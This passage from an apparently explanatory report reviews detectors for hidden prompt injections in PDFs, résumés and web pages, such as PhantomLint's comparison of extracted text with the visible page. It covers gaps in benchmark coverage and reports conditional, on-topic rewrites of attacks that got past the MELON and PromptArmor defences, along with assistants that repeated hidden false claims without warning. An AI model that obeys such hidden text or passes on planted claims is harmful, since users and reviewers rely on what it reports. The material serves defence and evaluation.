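These results are strong for files from this generator. The comparison with PromptGuard is not entirely fair, because the main detector had been trained on thousands of similar files. The main detector also did badly on some hiding methods left out of its training. When the first letters of lines or words spelled out the instructions, it ranked the injected file above its match in only 42.4% of pairs, worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that it would work on ordinary PDFs, scanned documents or attackers who adapt to it.

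The F1 score understates how much the false alarms would matter in practice, because a third of the test files were injected, while hidden instructions in real papers seem to be rare. If a conference received 10,000 papers and ten had hidden instructions (invented figures), a detector with the same error rates would probably flag all ten, along with about 400 harmless papers.

### PhantomLint: comparing the file with the page

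PhantomLint, which Murray built at the University of Melbourne, needs no training on examples of hidden text. It works as follows:

1. It extracts each block of text from a PDF or web page.
2. It looks for wording similar to ten suspicious phrases, such as requests for a positive review.
3. If it finds any, it makes an image of that part of the page and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read what is visible.
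4. It compares the two versions. Suspicious words that are in the file but not in the image are probably hidden.

The comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid the text. It also prevents false alarms on papers that openly discuss prompt injection, because their examples are visible on the page. OCR can read some nearly white text that people can't, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first.

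Murray tested it on 3,402 documents in three groups:

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Made for the test, each with a hidden prompt | 26 | Found all 26 |
| Papers accepted at ICML 2025 | 3,257 | 3 false alarms |
| Real documents with hidden prompts | 113 | Found all 113 |
| Real documents with visible prompts | 6 | No false alarms |

The last two rows make up the third group. The hidden prompts came from 65 CVs, 42 preprints, three blog posts, two theses and a book chapter. Most of the prompts in CVs were instructions to recommend the candidate, but one in a preprint was meant to catch reviewers who used chatbots.

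The 113 successes show that the comparison works on real files, but they give little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar wording. Murray started with known cases and found most of the others by searching Google for common phrases, several of which are also on PhantomLint's list. Both the search and the detector could have missed a hidden prompt with different wording.

The ICML result is similarly uncertain. Murray chose those papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted submissions, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them. The false alarm rate of 0.092% is therefore better established than the rate of missed prompts.

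That rate is far below the 4.0% in CrackedPDFs, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian deliberately included harmless files that resembled the injected ones. Few ordinary research papers contain anything like a request to an AI reviewer.

Hidden instructions can be harder to identify in other real documents. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) compared a rule-based detector with one that uses a vision-language model, which can read images. A manual check of résumés flagged by only one detector found that the rule-based detector was right 60% of the time and the vision-language detector 48.2% of the time. Causes of false alarms included decorative text in the background colour, leftover watermarks and hallucinations by the vision-language model.

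Hidden text alone is poor evidence of an attack. In Li's sample of ordinary Office files, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text and 71% of presentations had speaker notes. PhantomLint avoids flagging such files by searching for suspicious phrases, but this makes it dependent on its list of those phrases.

PhantomLint and CrackedPDFs are about the first factor, the chance that a hidden instruction reaches the model, which a good detector reduces. Neither measures whether the model would then obey it.

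### What a narrow test leaves out

Hidden text can mislead a model without containing an instruction. In a report, Li hid a false claim that a company held a security certification, then asked four chat assistants and four coding agents about the file, ten times each. In 52 of 80 trials, the answer repeated the claim without any warning. In another test, a spreadsheet stored a total as 1,000,000 but showed it as $1,000, because of a normal Excel setting that displays figures in thousands. The systems reported the stored number without comment in 70 of 80 trials. A study of hidden instructions would exclude both cases, since neither file contains instructions for the model.

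Such a study also excludes visible instructions, which most existing tests contain. Chang and colleagues used their nine dimensions to classify nine prompt injection benchmarks. Most concentrate on attacks that are visible, plainly worded, unconditional and contained in one piece of text, and that don't try to change the agent's memory. Hidden instructions appear mainly in benchmarks designed to include them. A study limited to hidden text therefore helps fill a gap, but it can't replace the other benchmarks.

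To look for gaps, Chang and colleagues considered the dimensions two at a time. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of answers, which makes 144 combinations. Nineteen of these (13%) did not appear in any benchmark. Most of the gaps were in combinations of two less common properties, such as an instruction that is both hidden and conditional. Of the 36 combinations of this kind, 15 (42%) were untested.

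The 13% probably makes coverage look better than it is. One example in one benchmark was enough to count a combination as covered, and a full description of an attack has nine answers rather than two, which gives 512 possibilities. Large benchmarks can also lack variety. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different prompts but only four attack scenarios. However, Chang and colleagues chose the nine benchmarks for their diversity and didn't try to include every existing one, so another benchmark may fill some of the gaps.

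Their experiment with 40 attacks rewritten to be conditional, on-topic and content-only shows why the gaps matter. The rewritten attacks succeeded more often with every model and defence in the table:

| Model and defence | Original attacks that succeeded | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no defence | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna with MELON | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
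| GPT-5.6-Luna with PromptArmor | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 2 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-4o mini, no defence | 0 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked and checks whether it behaves the same way. A conditional instruction can stay inactive during this check, which may be why MELON didn't help. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. The rewriting sometimes changed the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the three properties may not be the only cause of the increases. Even so, testing only the original 40 attacks would have made GPT-4o mini seem safe.

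Forty failures are also weaker evidence than they appear. If an attack worked 7% of the time, 40 independent attempts would all fail in about one experiment in 18, and this calculation applies only to more attacks of the same kind. A single success, by contrast, shows that a model isn't immune.

A low success rate for hidden instructions could mean that the model recognised the instructions and ignored them, that the extraction software never passed them to the model, or that the model was too weak to carry them out. Only the first explanation gives any reason to expect the model to resist a visible instruction in an email, and researchers would still need to test that separately.

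Concluding from this that the whole application is secure would be an even larger step. Suppose the bookkeeping service ignored every hidden instruction in a test of 1,000 invoices. The test didn't examine the server or the database, so the server might still return the garage's invoice to the bakery's employee, and the database might still execute part of a supplier's name as a command.

### What a restricted study should state

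Chang and colleagues provide a checklist that asks the developers of benchmarks and defences to state which kinds of attack they tested and which they deliberately left out. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a success rate is meant to measure before comparing it with another, and reporting how accurate the judge is for each system. For hidden instructions, readers need at least the following details. The example is an invented test of the bookkeeping service:

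| Detail | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A supplier who can change only the invoice | Readers may apply the result to employees, who can type to the assistant |
| Entry route | A PDF that the service reads when an employee asks about it | Readers may apply it to emails or web pages |
| Visibility | White text, checked in an ordinary PDF viewer | "Hidden" could mean white text, a disguised font or a comment |
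| Model and version | The exact model, its settings and the date of the test | A later version may behave differently under the same name |
| Extraction method | The program and version, and how many files' text it passed on | A failure to read looks like a refusal to obey |
| Baseline | The same invoices and question without the hidden text | Ordinary errors count as successful attacks |
| Number of attempts | One attempt on each of 100 invoices | Readers may compare a single try with the best of 392 |
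| Exclusions | Visible instructions, false facts, direct injection, jailbreaks, SQL and API flaws | Silence about an attack looks like protection from it |

With these details, the researchers could report that white text reached the model from 60 of 100 invoices, that the model followed it in 15, and that the model made none of the same changes when the text was absent. Another team could then repeat the test with different extraction software and see whether the 60 or the 15 changes.
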